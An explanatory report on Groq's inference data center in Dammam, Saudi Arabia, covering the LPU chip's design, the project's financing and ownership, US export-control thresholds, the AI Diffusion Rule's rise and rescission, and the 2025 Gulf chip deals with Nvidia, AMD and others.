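# Groq's Saudi data center, US chip export controls and Gulf AI policy

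## What Groq built in Saudi Arabia

Groq is a US company that designs chips for running AI models and rents access to them over the internet. Jonathan Ross, who had worked on Google's AI chip, started it in 2016. Groq is unrelated to Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI. In December 2024, Groq installed thousands of its chips in Dammam, a port city on Saudi Arabia's Gulf coast, with backing from Aramco, the Saudi state oil company. In February 2025, it announced that Saudi Arabia had committed $1.5 billion to expand the operation.

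The US government restricts exports of advanced AI chips. In January 2025, weeks after Groq's hardware reached Dammam, it published the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have capped such exports to most countries. In May 2025 it announced that it would rescind the rule, and that month Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates struck much larger chip deals with US companies. The Dammam project is an early and fairly small case in the dispute over how much advanced computing hardware the US should let Gulf states host, and on what terms.

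Groq's data center in Dammam runs inference, which means using a trained AI model to get answers. Developers first train the model through a long computation that sets its internal numbers, called weights. Groq argues that inference is often the most expensive part of using AI at scale, according to Semafor's *HUMAIN deploys OpenAI's new models with Groq* (2025), and the company's whole business depends on inference.

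### The chip

Groq sells its chip as the Language Processing Unit, or LPU. Its engineers' papers use an older name, Tensor Streaming Processor, for the same design.

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and the hardware has to read the model's weights again for each one. The speed of the answer therefore often depends on how fast the weights can move from memory to the arithmetic units. A GPU, the more general chip that Nvidia sells, usually keeps the weights in separate memory chips beside the processor. Groq put the memory on the processor itself, where data can move at up to 80 terabytes per second, according to Groq's product sheet (2024).

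The other unusual choice was to leave out caches and arbiters, the parts of an ordinary processor that determine which data goes where while a program runs (Abts, Ross and colleagues, *Think Fast*, 2020). Groq's compiler, the software that translates a model into instructions, schedules all of this in advance, down to the clock cycle, so the same job takes the same time on every run.

The first-generation chip measures 25 by 29 millimeters and carries 26.8 billion transistors, made on a 14-nanometer process, which was not the newest even in 2020. Abts and colleagues give its peak speed as 820 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers. The figure follows from the layout. The chip has four grids of 320 by 320 units, each unit does one multiplication and one addition per clock cycle, and at 1 GHz there are a billion cycles in a second:

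$$4 \times 320 \times 320 \times 2 \times 10^{9} \approx 819 \text{ trillion operations per second}$$

At the chip's normal clock speed of 900 MHz, the same calculation gives about 737 trillion operations per second, which Groq's product sheet rounds to "up to 750". The sheet lists 188 trillion for 16-bit numbers. ALCF, the computing facility at Argonne National Laboratory in the US, lists the same figures in the guide to its Groq machines, but they look like the manufacturer's specifications rather than ALCF's own measurements.

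The price of fast memory is that there is very little of it. Each chip holds 220 mebibytes, or about 230 million bytes, and instructions have to fit in there along with the weights. Take a model with 120 billion parameters (that is, 120 billion weights) and store each in one byte. It fills 120 billion bytes, so it needs at least

$$\frac{120 \times 10^{9}}{230 \times 10^{6}} \approx 520 \text{ chips}$$

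before any room for working data. Squeezing each weight into half a byte still leaves about 260. An LPU by itself is close to useless for a large language model, and Groq's chip counts sound more impressive than they should to anyone used to counting GPUs.

So the connections between chips matter as much as the chips themselves. *A Software-defined Tensor Streaming Multiprocessor for Large-scale Machine Learning* (Abts, Kimmell and colleagues, 2022) describes a system with eight chips in a node and nine nodes in a rack. Each chip also works as a network switch, and software schedules the traffic between chips just as it does inside them. The largest system in that design links 145 racks, or 10,440 chips, with just over 2 terabytes of memory in total. The 19,000 chips that Groq later reported in Dammam would exceed that limit, so unless Groq has changed the design, they work as several separate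 systems.

Groq's announcements about Dammam leave out which generation of chip stands there. It was probably the first. SiliconANGLE's *AI model-optimized chip developer Groq receives $1.5B commitment from Saudi Arabia* (2025) describes the rack that Groq was selling at the time as 64 chips with 12 petaflops of 16-bit performance, and 64 times 188 trillion is 12 petaflops almost exactly. (The 2022 design has 72 chips in a rack. Perhaps the ninth node is a spare.)

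Both technical papers present LPUs as suitable for training models as well as for inference. Groq has since sold them only for inference, and journalists covering the Saudi project generally treat them as unsuitable for anything else.

### From memorandum to working site

Groq was short of capacity when the Saudi project began. In August 2024 it had about 200 employees, and about 300,000 developers were using its cloud service, GroqCloud, nearly all of them for free. Ross told Fortune (2024) that Groq had opened paid access to just over 30 customers because it lacked the machines to serve more. Investors had just put in $640 million at a valuation of $2.8 billion, but Groq still had a great deal to gain from a partner willing to pay for a whole data center.

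Groq's partner was Aramco Digital, Aramco's technology subsidiary. The two companies signed a memorandum of understanding in March 2024 at LEAP, a yearly technology fair in Riyadh. In a joint statement that September, they promised "the world's largest inferencing data center" (Groq, 2024), which was to process billions of tokens a day by the end of the year and hundreds of billions a day in 2025. Aramco Digital planned to sell access through its own online marketplace.

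Ross told the press that the site would start with 19,000 LPUs by the end of 2024 and that the partners were considering 200,000 later, as The Decoder reported in *Oil giant builds world's largest AI inference center in Saudi Arabia*. Aramco would pay, and Ross put the cost in the nine figures, or between $100 million and $1 billion. Saudi Arabia offered cheap energy, empty land and a location within 100 milliseconds of four billion people. Ross did not expect US export restrictions to interfere with the project and said that Groq had been open with the Commerce Department about its plans.

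Groq shipped the hardware in December on several Boeing 747s. Middle East AI News' *Groq opens EMEA's largest AI compute centre in Saudi Arabia* (2025) reports that the shipment contained hundreds of racks with "tens of thousands" of LPUs, and that 19,000 were in operation when the center opened in February. At 64 to 72 chips a rack, 19,000 chips would fill roughly 260 to 300 racks, which is consistent with the reported rack count. The larger chip count is either imprecise or includes hardware that was not yet running.

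In its announcement of February 10, 2025, *Saudi Arabia Announces $1.5 Billion Expansion to Fuel AI-powered Economy*, Groq made its best-known claim about Dammam, that it had brought the December cluster online "in just eight days". There is no outside confirmation. Eight days is plausible for getting a first cluster to run in a building that already had power and cooling, but the data center as a whole took longer. Middle East AI News reported that the two companies' teams built and configured the systems through the whole holiday season, and Groq itself dates the site's customer traffic from February.

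If the site did open with 19,000 chips, it had about 4.4 terabytes of on-chip memory, enough to hold about 36 copies of the 120-billion-parameter model mentioned above at one byte per weight. Together, those chips could in theory perform about 14 quintillion 8-bit operations per second.

In May 2025 the Saudi state launched Humain, an AI company run by Tareq Amin, who had headed Aramco Digital when it struck the deal with Groq. Groq became "an official inference provider" for Humain, but the title was not exclusive, and Humain soon named other providers. In August Humain and Groq began hosting OpenAI's two new open-weight models, gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B. OpenAI had published the models' weights, so anyone with suitable hardware could run them without its involvement. Humain claimed more than 500 tokens per second for the larger model and more than 1,000 for the smaller, according to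 Arab News' *Saudi Arabia hosts first regional deployment of OpenAI models through HUMAIN-Groq partnership* (2025). The companies did not disclose the commercial terms.

### What the $1.5 billion was

Almost every account of the project mentions the $1.5 billion, but they disagree about who was paying whom. Groq announced a "commitment from the Kingdom of Saudi Arabia" for "expanded delivery" of its hardware, which sounds like a customer's order. SiliconANGLE, citing Reuters, reported that the money would go toward expanding the Dammam data center. The Saudi communications ministry, MCIT, presented it in *Saudi Arabia Solidifies Its Position as a Regional and Global Hub* (2025) as an investment announced jointly by Groq and Aramco Digital, and Middle East AI News also described it as a combined investment by Aramco and Groq. If so, part of the $1.5 billion would be Groq's own money.

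The announced $1.5 billion was almost certainly not a purchase of Groq shares. Groq's last valuation before the announcement was $2.8 billion, so buying $1.5 billion of new shares at that price would have given the Saudi side about a third of the company. Later accounts of Groq's investors show no such stake.

The better evidence suggests that Groq was paid as it delivered. In July 2025 The Information, a technology news site, cited unnamed sources as saying that Groq wanted to raise $300 million to $500 million to fulfil its Saudi contracts. According to Middle East AI News's summary, *Groq seeks $500 million to fulfil Saudi orders*, the same report put Groq's expected 2025 revenue from its Saudi data center business at about $500 million. A company that had already received $1.5 billion would not need to borrow or sell shares to fulfil those contracts. The commitment looks like an upper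 limit on future payments, with Groq paying for the hardware until it delivered.

It is unclear whether the $1.5 billion included the first 19,000 chips. In February Groq described the money as following on from the December installation, but by May it was calling the Dammam opening "part of" the $1.5 billion. The sum would have covered the largest plan, for 200,000 LPUs, only on generous assumptions, because it works out to $7,500 per chip, including each chip's share of racks, cabling and building.

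Weeks after the report about Saudi orders, The Information reported that Groq had cut its forecast of 2025 revenue from $2 billion to $500 million. TrendForce's *Groq Cuts 2025 Revenue Projection by USD 1.5B* (2025) relays the figures from a Business Korea article that drew on The Information. *Groq's Revenue Woes, Waabi's Driverless Trucks, AI Healthcare & E-com Agent Wars* (2025), a broadcast by The Information with the reporter Miles Kruppa, confirms that the site published the original story. Groq blamed a shortage of data center capacity, and its spokesperson would not say whether the Saudi contract was the cause.

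The $1.5 billion cut from Groq's forecast equals the Saudi commitment, but that doesn't establish a link between them. Groq had never said that it would book the whole commitment in one year, and the earlier report put Saudi revenue in 2025 at only $500 million. There are other reasons to suspect a link. Business Korea's industry sources thought that the Saudi deal had probably slipped. The Information reported that after signing with Groq, Saudi Arabia had begun importing Nvidia and AMD chips, which then competed for the same data center space. Groq's explanation for the cut and the Saudi explanation would then be largely the same. And if $500 million was now the forecast for the entire company, either nearly all of Groq's business was Saudi or the Saudi part had shrunk too. Groq told investors to expect $1.2 billion in 2026 and $1.9 billion in 2027, both below its original forecast for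 2025.

Nobody outside the two parties can say how much of the commitment Saudi Arabia has paid. Neither side has published the contract, a delivery schedule or any record of payments. When the Saudi communications minister met Ross in October 2025, MCIT's *Minister of communications Meets with Groq Founder and CEO* (2025) reported talks on "expanding collaboration" but gave no figures. A month later, Fortune (2025) gave megawatts for Humain's agreements with AMD and Qualcomm, but for Groq it reported only that there was a partnership.

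### Dammam after the Nvidia deal

In December 2025 Nvidia licensed Groq's chip technology and hired Ross, Groq's president Sunny Madra and other engineers. The license is non-exclusive, so Groq kept its designs and its legal independence. Press reports put the price at around $20 billion, as The Next Web noted in *Groq's $650M raise*. By March 2026 Nvidia was presenting the Groq 3 LPX, its own inference system built on the licensed designs.

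Groq was left with its software and data centers, and it built a business on them. Groq (2026) announced $650 million of new capital in June and described itself as an operator of inference clouds, with 13 data centers across North America, Europe, the Middle East and Asia-Pacific. It plans to equip them with Nvidia's LPX systems and other hardware, so any new hardware in Dammam might come from Nvidia, whose chips Groq had set out to replace. In August it raised another $350 million at a valuation of $3.5 billion, about half its September 2025 valuation, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Valuation Drops from $6.9 Billion to $3.5 Billion*.

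The June statement places Groq in the Middle East but doesn't name Dammam. Dammam may be the site it refers to, or one of them, but that is only a reasonable guess. The Next Web describes Groq's goal of 200 megawatts by the end of 2027 as a quadrupling, so all 13 sites together drew on about 50 megawatts in mid-2026, an average of less than 4 each. If Dammam is one of those sites, its capacity is below that total.

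Output is harder to judge. At the 2025 opening, Ross promised at least 25 million tokens per second by the end of March, or about 15 trillion a week, which Middle East AI News took as a target for the Saudi site. In June 2026 Groq reported "trillions" of tokens a week for all its data centers combined. Unless "trillions" means 15 trillion or more, the whole company was handling less in mid-2026 than Dammam was supposed to be able to handle a year earlier. The site could still have met the target, because it could have had the promised capacity without using all of it.

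The largest gap in the public record is who owns the data center. In February 2025 Groq wrote of "its" data center in Dammam, and it sold the site's output to customers worldwide through GroqCloud. By August Arab News was placing Groq's hardware inside Humain's "sovereign" data centers, where Saudi law governs the handling of data. Arab News cannot have meant Humain's own new buildings, because Bloomberg Law's *Saudi's Humain to Open Data Centers With US Chips in 2026* (2025) reported that same month that Humain had only just broken ground in Riyadh and Dammam (a separate site from Groq's). Those sites, of up to 100 megawatts each, would open in 2026. In July Middle East AI News had described the existing site as one that Groq operated in partnership with Aramco Digital. Humain may have taken over the building in between, or Arab News may have used the phrase loosely for a site that Aramco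 Digital still held. Neither Groq nor Humain has said who owns the building or the chips, how many chips now run there, or whether anyone has started on the 200,000.

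## Why the chips need a US license and what the Diffusion Rule would have changed

Groq needed US permission to send its racks to Dammam because US law treats a shipment out of the country as an export, even when a company is only supplying its own site. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, keeps a list of goods that need a license for certain destinations. The list includes advanced AI chips under the code 3A090 and computers and circuit boards that contain them under 4A090, so mounting LPUs in racks does not remove the license requirement.

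### How the rules measure a chip

The current thresholds date from October 2023, when BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) rewrote the 3A090 entry that the bureau had created a year earlier. They rest on two numbers. The first is total processing performance, or TPP:

$$\text{TPP} = 2 \times \text{MacTOPS} \times \text{bit length of the operation}$$

MacTOPS is how many trillion multiply-and-add steps the chip could in theory perform each second. The 2 is there because the industry counts a multiplication and an addition as two operations. If a chip can work at several bit lengths, its TPP is the highest of the results.

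The second number, performance density, is TPP divided by the area of the chip in square millimeters. It catches small, efficient chips that a buyer could combine in large numbers. Two paragraphs of the entry cover processing chips (a third covers high-bandwidth memory), and a data center chip falls under one of the two if it meets both conditions in any row:

| Paragraph | TPP | Performance density |
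|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a | 4,800 or more | any |
| 3A090.a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b | 2,400 to under 4,800 | 1.6 to under 5.92 |
| 3A090.b | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to under 5.92 |

Groq does not appear to have published an export classification for the LPU, so the following is a calculation from its product specifications and not an official finding. The chip performs about 750 trillion 8-bit operations per second (a figure that already counts each multiply-and-add as two) and measures 25 by 29 millimeters:

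$$\text{TPP} \approx 750 \times 8 = 6{,}000 \qquad \text{density} \approx \frac{6{,}000}{25 \times 29} \approx 8.3$$

That puts the LPU in 3A090.a on either test. Its 16-bit speed gives a TPP of about 3,000, which on its own would put it in 3A090.b, but the higher result counts. Slowing the chip by a fifth to get under 4,800 wouldn't have helped, because the density test would still have put it in 3A090.a. By these formulas, Groq would have had to cut the chip's speed by about 60% to take it out of 3A090 altogether.

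BIS widened the entry in 2023 to catch chips that were "still useful for training advanced AI with military applications", according to Export Compliance Daily. That reason applies poorly to the LPU, which Groq sells only for inference. But the thresholds measure a chip's arithmetic performance, regardless of how the customer intends to use it.

### The license duty for Saudi Arabia

The first controls, in October 2022, targeted China. The 2023 rules, which took effect on November 17, extended them to Saudi Arabia, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* (2023). BIS sorts countries into lettered groups by the kind of risk it sees in them. The new license requirement covered groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, except for some close partners. Saudi Arabia is in D:4 because of concerns about missile technology. D:5 consists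 of countries under US arms embargoes, including China.

BIS worried mainly that Chinese buyers would get the chips through third countries or through their own subsidiaries abroad, so its review policy for Saudi Arabia was mild. It presumed that it would approve an application unless the recipient had its headquarters or ultimate parent company in Macau or a D:5 country, in which case it presumed denial. Even under a presumption of approval, officials can still refuse or delay a license, or attach conditions to it.

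So the license requirement was about four months old when Groq and Aramco Digital signed their memorandum in March 2024, and Groq planned the project with it in mind. In February 2025 the company said it had obtained the licenses needed to ship its chips to Dammam, according to Reuters' *AI chip startup Groq secures $1.5 billion commitment from Saudi Arabia* (2025). The article also describes the chips as subject to US export controls, which is consistent with the calculation above.

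That sentence is nearly all that is public about the licenses. US law keeps license applications confidential unless the government decides that releasing them is in the national interest, and Groq has not disclosed the details. The public therefore doesn't know how many chips the licenses covered, who the approved users were, or what security or reporting measures BIS required.

It is also unclear whether the licenses covered the expansion. They seem more likely to have covered only the chips Groq flew over in December. Groq must have had a license for those, unless it broke the law, but the partners were still "considering" the 200,000 LPUs. A license normally names a quantity, and it would be odd to hold one for a purchase that nobody had yet agreed to make. Still, Groq made the statement at the time of the $1.5 billion announcement, so readers could easily take it to cover everything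 that money would buy.

### What the Diffusion Rule would have added

The AI Diffusion Rule would have kept the thresholds but changed nearly everything else. BIS (2025) made the rule effective on January 13, 2025, but gave exporters until May 15 to comply with most of it. Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence “Diffusion” Rulemaking* (2025) describes the rule's core as a worldwide license requirement for advanced chips, with exceptions. The rule also put the weights of the most advanced closed models under export control for the first time.

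How hard the requirement would bite depended on the country. The top group consisted of the United States and 18 allies, including Japan, Germany, the United Kingdom and Taiwan, and most chips could go there with little trouble. At the other end were Macau and the D:5 countries, for which BIS presumed denial. Everyone else was in the middle, and CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 740* (2025), a copy of the list of allies, confirms that Saudi Arabia was not in the top group. (Only 10 of the 27 European Union members were, which put Poland and Portugal in the same category as Saudi Arabia.)

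Each middle country got a national cap of 790 million TPP for 2025 through 2027. BIS would presume approval of license applications until licensed shipments reached the cap, and denial afterwards, according to ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow*. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* equates the cap with about 50,000 high-end GPUs, which works out to 15,800 TPP each, the rating of Nvidia's H100. A government could double its country's cap to 1.58 billion TPP by making certain commitments to the United States. The official list of countries with the higher cap was still blank in July 2025.

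There were two ways around the cap. Small orders could ship without a license under an exception for "low processing performance", which BIS's *Part 740* limits to 26.9 million TPP per recipient per calendar year, or about 1,700 H100s. A company could also apply to become a trusted operator, or "validated end user", by meeting US security standards at its data centers.

The trusted-operator program offered universal and national status. Companies based in the United States or an allied country could seek universal status, which would let them place up to 7% of their worldwide AI computing capacity in any one middle country. Companies based anywhere outside the countries of concern could seek national status, one country at a time. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) puts the limit for national status at the equivalent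 of 320,000 advanced GPUs over two years, more than six times the ordinary cap for an entire country.

### Dammam under the cap

At 6,000 TPP per chip, the 19,000 LPUs in Dammam total 114 million TPP, or about 14% of the Saudi cap. The 200,000 that the partners were considering would total 1.2 billion, about one and a half times the cap. Groq shipped the first batch in December 2024, before the period that the cap covered, so those chips would probably not have counted. Without them, the total is just under 1.1 billion, still well over the cap. Even with a doubled cap, Groq's expansion would have used more than two-thirds of what Saudi Arabia could import under license in three years, leaving less than a third for other chips, including Humain's Nvidia chips.

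Measuring by TPP also puts Groq's LPU at a disadvantage. Holding one copy of a 120-billion-parameter model at one byte per weight takes at least 520 LPUs, or 3.1 million TPP. Two H100s, with 80 gigabytes of memory each, can hold the same model and total about 32,000 TPP. This hundredfold gap exaggerates the difference in useful work, because a large group of LPUs answers faster and can serve many users from one copy. Still, a Saudi planner working under a fixed TPP limit would have had good reason to choose GPUs.

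The small-order exception would have helped little at this scale because it allowed only about 4,480 LPUs a year, or roughly 60 to 70 racks.

Who owned and ran the racks could have mattered a good deal. According to BIS (2025), chips exported under an ordinary license counted against the host country's cap, so the Dammam racks would have used part of the Saudi allowance even under American ownership. ArentFox Schiff, however, read the rule as presuming approval for any recipient headquartered in the United States or an allied country. On that reading, Groq could have kept getting licenses in its own name after the cap was full, while Aramco Digital would have faced a presumption of denial.

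Universal trusted status would have suited a company as large as Microsoft but been nearly useless to Groq, because it would have limited Groq to placing 7% of its capacity in Saudi Arabia. Groq would have needed about 270,000 LPUs worldwide to place 19,000 there, and almost three million to place 200,000.

National status was the realistic route to the full expansion. Its limit, converted at the H100's rating, was about 5 billion TPP, or more than 800,000 LPUs. Aramco Digital could have applied as a Saudi company and Groq as an American one, so ownership would mainly have determined which company had to satisfy US officials about security. The Diffusion Rule would have allowed a 200,000-chip site in Dammam, but only with an approval that nobody had yet received, from a program that BIS had only just designed.

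### The argument over the rule

The Biden administration wanted to spread American chips abroad while keeping the most important computing capacity in the United States. The White House fact sheet presented trusted status as a way for companies to expand quickly "while keeping frontier training at home". Caps would limit the size of clusters in countries that had made no security commitments, and the prospect of a higher cap would give governments and companies a reason to make them. Capping a country's total chip imports also helps against smuggling by limiting how many chips could be re-exported.

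*The AI Diffusion Framework* (Harithas, 2025), a paper for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, described the Diffusion Rule as a shift from restrictions on China and a few other countries to a framework that determined who could import chips, how many they could import, where the chips could be installed and how operators had to secure them. Much of the opposition to the rule stemmed from this shift. The 2023 rules required licenses for exports to Saudi Arabia and about forty other countries because the chips might be sent on elsewhere, whereas the Diffusion Rule limited how much computing power even a friendly country could have, regardless of whether the chips stayed there.

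ArentFox Schiff questioned giving every country the same allocation, and it is hard to defend 790 million TPP as the right number for both India and Malta. The rule's defenders could reply that a large country could host several trusted operators, each with its own allowance, so the cap was never the true limit on a country that cooperated. That is a fair answer for India, but a weaker one for a country where the only likely builder is one state-backed company. Relying on these allowances also leaves a great deal to the discretion of US officials.

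Opponents also warned that countries short of American chips would buy Chinese ones. In 2025 this was more of a long-term risk than an immediate one, since Chinese manufacturers were struggling to supply their home market. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips* notes that on the day the Trump administration announced the end of the rule, it also warned that using Huawei's Ascend chips risked violating US export controls. A Saudi company that turned to Huawei would therefore have taken a legal risk as well as a technical one.

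If the rule was meant to keep frontier training in the United States, it is unclear why it would have counted Dammam's inference chips, which have a fifth of a gigabyte of memory, at the same rate as chips built for training. One reason may be that arithmetic performance is easy to check from a data sheet, while an exemption for "inference chips" would invite manufacturers to relabel their products. Another may be that inference is itself a security concern. BIS has since moved toward that view. In justifying the agency's latest rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) refers to computing power that can train "and run" advanced models for military and intelligence purposes. These are decent reasons to control the LPU, but they don't show that TPP is the right unit for rationing it.

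### An announcement without a rescission

On May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, BIS announced that it would rescind the Diffusion Rule. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, BIS promised to publish a rescission notice, told enforcement officials not to enforce the rule in the meantime, and said a replacement would come "in the future". In practice, this ended the caps and the new control on model weights, and news reports generally treated the rule as gone, but BIS did not publish the notice for another 18 months. As late as August 2026, the text of the regulations on CustomsMobile still included instructions for applicants on how to calculate TPP for countries with a national allocation.

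The Diffusion Rule added caps, but it also rewrote the 2023 requirements and moved parts of them to another section of the regulations. It was therefore unclear which requirements would still apply if nobody enforced the new version. After receiving questions about this, BIS stated in guidance at the end of May 2026 that the 2023 license requirement for companies headquartered in China and other D:5 countries was still in force (Holland & Knight, 2026).

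In practice, the position was clearer for Saudi Arabia. Both the 2023 rules and the unenforced Diffusion Rule required a license, and the US government consistently acted as though one was necessary. In November 2025 it approved chip exports to Humain and to the Emirati company G42, which would have been pointless if exporters no longer needed a license. A company that shipped LPUs to Dammam without one in 2025 or 2026, assuming the rule no longer applied, would have taken a serious legal risk.

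According to Pillsbury, Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Comptroller General, who heads the Government Accountability Office, in November 2025 to determine whether the May press release was legally a "rule". Agencies have to submit rules to Congress before they take effect, and BIS had treated the press release as only an announcement.

On February 26, 2026, BIS sent the White House budget office a final replacement rule called "AI Action Plan Implementation", but withdrew it in March, as Chemical Facility Security News (2026) reported. The government's regulatory agenda had described the plan as a "more streamlined framework" for deploying American AI abroad. BIS gave no public reason for the withdrawal, and it is not known how the draft would have affected Saudi Arabia.

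### The rules in late 2026

BIS formally rescinded the Diffusion Rule on November 19, 2026, in its rule on remote access, which states that BIS never enforced the Diffusion Rule. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the new rule also restores the earlier license requirements for groups D:1, D:4 and D:5. Saudi Arabia therefore faces the same kind of requirement as when Groq shipped its first racks. Chips above the thresholds need a license, and there is no national cap. The rescission also removes the control on model weights and several of the license exceptions.

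Under a new part of the rule, data centers anywhere in the world need a license to supply large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China or another D:5 country, even if the chips arrived legally and never move. BIS also says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions or tighter chip licensing. The interim rule is in force while the public comments on it until January 2027, so the details may still change.

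The rule adds license requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion, but it exempts shipments to companies headquartered in the United States as long as the exporter reports them. The exemption does not cover Saudi Arabia, so an American company such as Groq still needs a license to send chips to its own racks in Dammam.

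## The Gulf deals of May 2025 and the case for and against them

The Diffusion Rule would have given Saudi Arabia the same cap as most other countries. On May 13, 2025, the Commerce Department announced that it would drop the rule. The same day, Nvidia and AMD announced large chip deals with Humain during President Trump's visit to the Gulf. Since then, the number of advanced chips a Gulf country can import has depended on what its government and companies negotiate with Washington.

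### What the companies announced

Nvidia (2025) described plans for Humain to build up to 500 megawatts of Saudi data centers over five years, with several hundred thousand of Nvidia's best GPUs. The first phase was to be a supercomputer with 18,000 GB300 chips. AMD (2025) announced that it and Humain would invest up to $10 billion in another 500 megawatts over the same period. Amazon's cloud business and Humain planned to spend more than $5 billion together on an "AI Zone", according to Amazon's *AWS and HUMAIN announce groundbreaking AI Zone to accelerate AI adoption*.

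Some of that week's totals are less reliable than they appear. *U.S. to Supply Middle Eastern AI Hubs* reports that Google, Oracle and others would invest a combined $80 billion in Humain. SemiAnalysis' *AI Arrives in the Middle East* gives a similar total, but its figure includes $20 billion that DataVolt, a Saudi developer, would spend on data centers in the United States rather than invest in Humain.

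The Nvidia order's first phase would by itself have broken the Saudi cap. Nvidia rates the GPU in a GB300 at about 15 quadrillion 4-bit operations per second, for a TPP of about 60,000, so 18,000 of them come to

$$18{,}000 \times 60{,}000 \approx 1.1 \text{ billion TPP}$$

against a three-year allowance of 790 million.

The Emirati deal was bigger and worked differently. The Commerce Department's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) describes a 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi that the Emirati company G42 would build, starting with 1 gigawatt. The two governments reserved its computing power for approved cloud providers and US hyperscalers (the companies that run the largest clouds, such as Microsoft and Amazon). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick promised American companies would operate the data centers. Humain, by contrast, was to build and run its own sites and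 find its own customers.

### Licenses and deliveries

The announced deals still needed US export licenses. In August 2025, Humain had permission from Saudi regulators to buy 18,000 Nvidia chips but was still waiting for US approval, as Capacity's *How Humain plans to use US chips* (2025) reported. On November 19, the Commerce Department authorized Humain and G42 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s each, according to its *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*.

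That is about 2.1 billion TPP per company, more than two and a half times the old cap and 18 times the total for Groq's 19,000 chips. The amount looks much smaller when measured in electricity. In a memo for the Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank, Mohammed Soliman estimates that each gigawatt of capacity requires roughly 500,000 chips. At that rate, 35,000 chips would use about 70 megawatts, less than 4% of the capacity Humain wants by 2030. Soliman thought the approval was valuable mainly as a precedent.

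The department made both approvals conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements" but did not publish them, and its statement contains no condition on Chinese equipment. Hawkins's Bloomberg report, *US approves sale of 35,000 AI chips to UAE’s G42, Saudis’ Humain*, cites unnamed sources who said that the wider agreements with the two governments include terms against diversion to adversaries. The sources would not describe the conditions on the chips. Humain had publicly vowed not to buy from Huawei, and G42 had earlier promised to divest from it. It is not known whether the licenses make either promise binding.

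The UAE has since gained easier access to US chips than Saudi Arabia. Its ambassador confirmed in May 2026 that the first Nvidia chips had arrived (UAE Embassy, *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership*). In July, BIS moved the country into a more trusted export group and let its government agencies and a list of approved companies import advanced chips without a license (Federal Register, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*, 2026). The approved companies include G42, its subsidiary Core42, Amazon, Apple and xAI (Freifeld, *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*, 2026). Saudi Arabia got nothing comparable. In November, BIS tightened licensing for five other countries.

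A country-by-country system can account for differences in risk that a flat cap ignored, but it also allows favoritism. In the July rule, BIS promised to "favorably review" applications involving MGX, an Emirati state-backed investor. *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026) reports that MGX had used a digital currency issued by a Trump family-linked company for a $2 billion investment. Senator Elizabeth Warren attacked the decision and called for Lutnick to testify. The investment doesn't prove that anyone bought the favorable treatment, but the administration can't easily show otherwise because the conditions are unpublished and there is no common standard.

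### Humain's suppliers in late 2026

Early in 2025, Groq still looked like the center of Saudi Arabia's plans. Computer Weekly's *Saudi Arabia to be global kingpin of AI grunt work* reported that Aramco was considering several sites that might hold as many as 3.5 million Groq chips, more than 180 times the number in Dammam. The May deals gave the central role to other companies, at least on paper.

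| Supplier | Announced plan | Latest known step |
|---|---|---|
| Groq | 19,000 LPUs in Dammam, 200,000 under consideration | In service since February 2025 |
| Nvidia | 500 MW over five years, starting with 18,000 GB300s | Expansion of up to 84 MW announced in October 2026 |
| AMD | 500 MW over five years, then a joint venture for up to 1 GW by 2030 | First systems live by August 2026 |
| Qualcomm | 200 MW of inference racks | First racks planned for 2026 |
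| Amazon | "AI Zone" costing more than $5 billion | Saudi cloud region due to open in 2026 |

At first Humain seemed to divide the work by type. OODA Loop's *Saudi’s new AI firm picks US chipmaker Groq for inference* described Groq as the choice for inference and Nvidia as the leader in training. In August 2025 Humain's chief executive, Tareq Amin, told Semafor that the company's data centers were sold out and that it hoped to expand its partnership with Groq. But by October Humain was also planning 200 megawatts of Qualcomm racks for inference services "in the Kingdom and globally", according to Covington (2025), the law firm that advised Qualcomm. That is almost exactly Groq's business in Dammam, and GPUs from AMD and Nvidia can do inference too. In December Nvidia licensed Groq's technology and hired its leaders.

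AMD's systems were the first from the May deals confirmed to be operating. On August 31, 2026, AMD, Cisco and Humain announced that AMD's MI355X chips were live and serving customers in Saudi Arabia "and beyond", according to TradeArabia's *AMD, Cisco and HUMAIN expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026). Evertiq's *AMD Instinct AI infrastructure goes live in Saudi Arabia* (2026) reports that the three companies plan up to 250 megawatts more from 2027. These systems are separate from the 100-megawatt first phase that AMD described in November 2025, which was to use a newer chip, the MI450. AMD originally promised "multi-exaflop" capacity, or a few quintillion operations per second, by early 2026. That target was modest, since Groq's 19,000 chips can in theory do about 14 quintillion, though the two companies may be counting different kinds of operation.

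Nvidia's position is less clear. EconoTimes' *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA* (2026), which draws on a report in The National, puts the October expansion at about 27,000 GPUs. Humain planned to start installing about 6,000 of them in the last quarter of 2026. These are from the Blackwell Ultra generation, which also includes the GB300. The other 21,000, from the newer Vera Rubin generation, would follow in mid-2027, subject to final agreements. If the last quarter of 2026 is the start date for all of Humain's Blackwell Ultra chips, the 18,000 GB300s announced in May 2025 were still not running 17 months later.

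Humain has not said whether the 84 megawatts count toward its earlier Nvidia targets. If they come on top of the first 18,000 chips, the total is 45,000, more than the November 2025 approval covers even without AMD's chips. Humain or its customers would then need further licenses.

### Computing as an export industry

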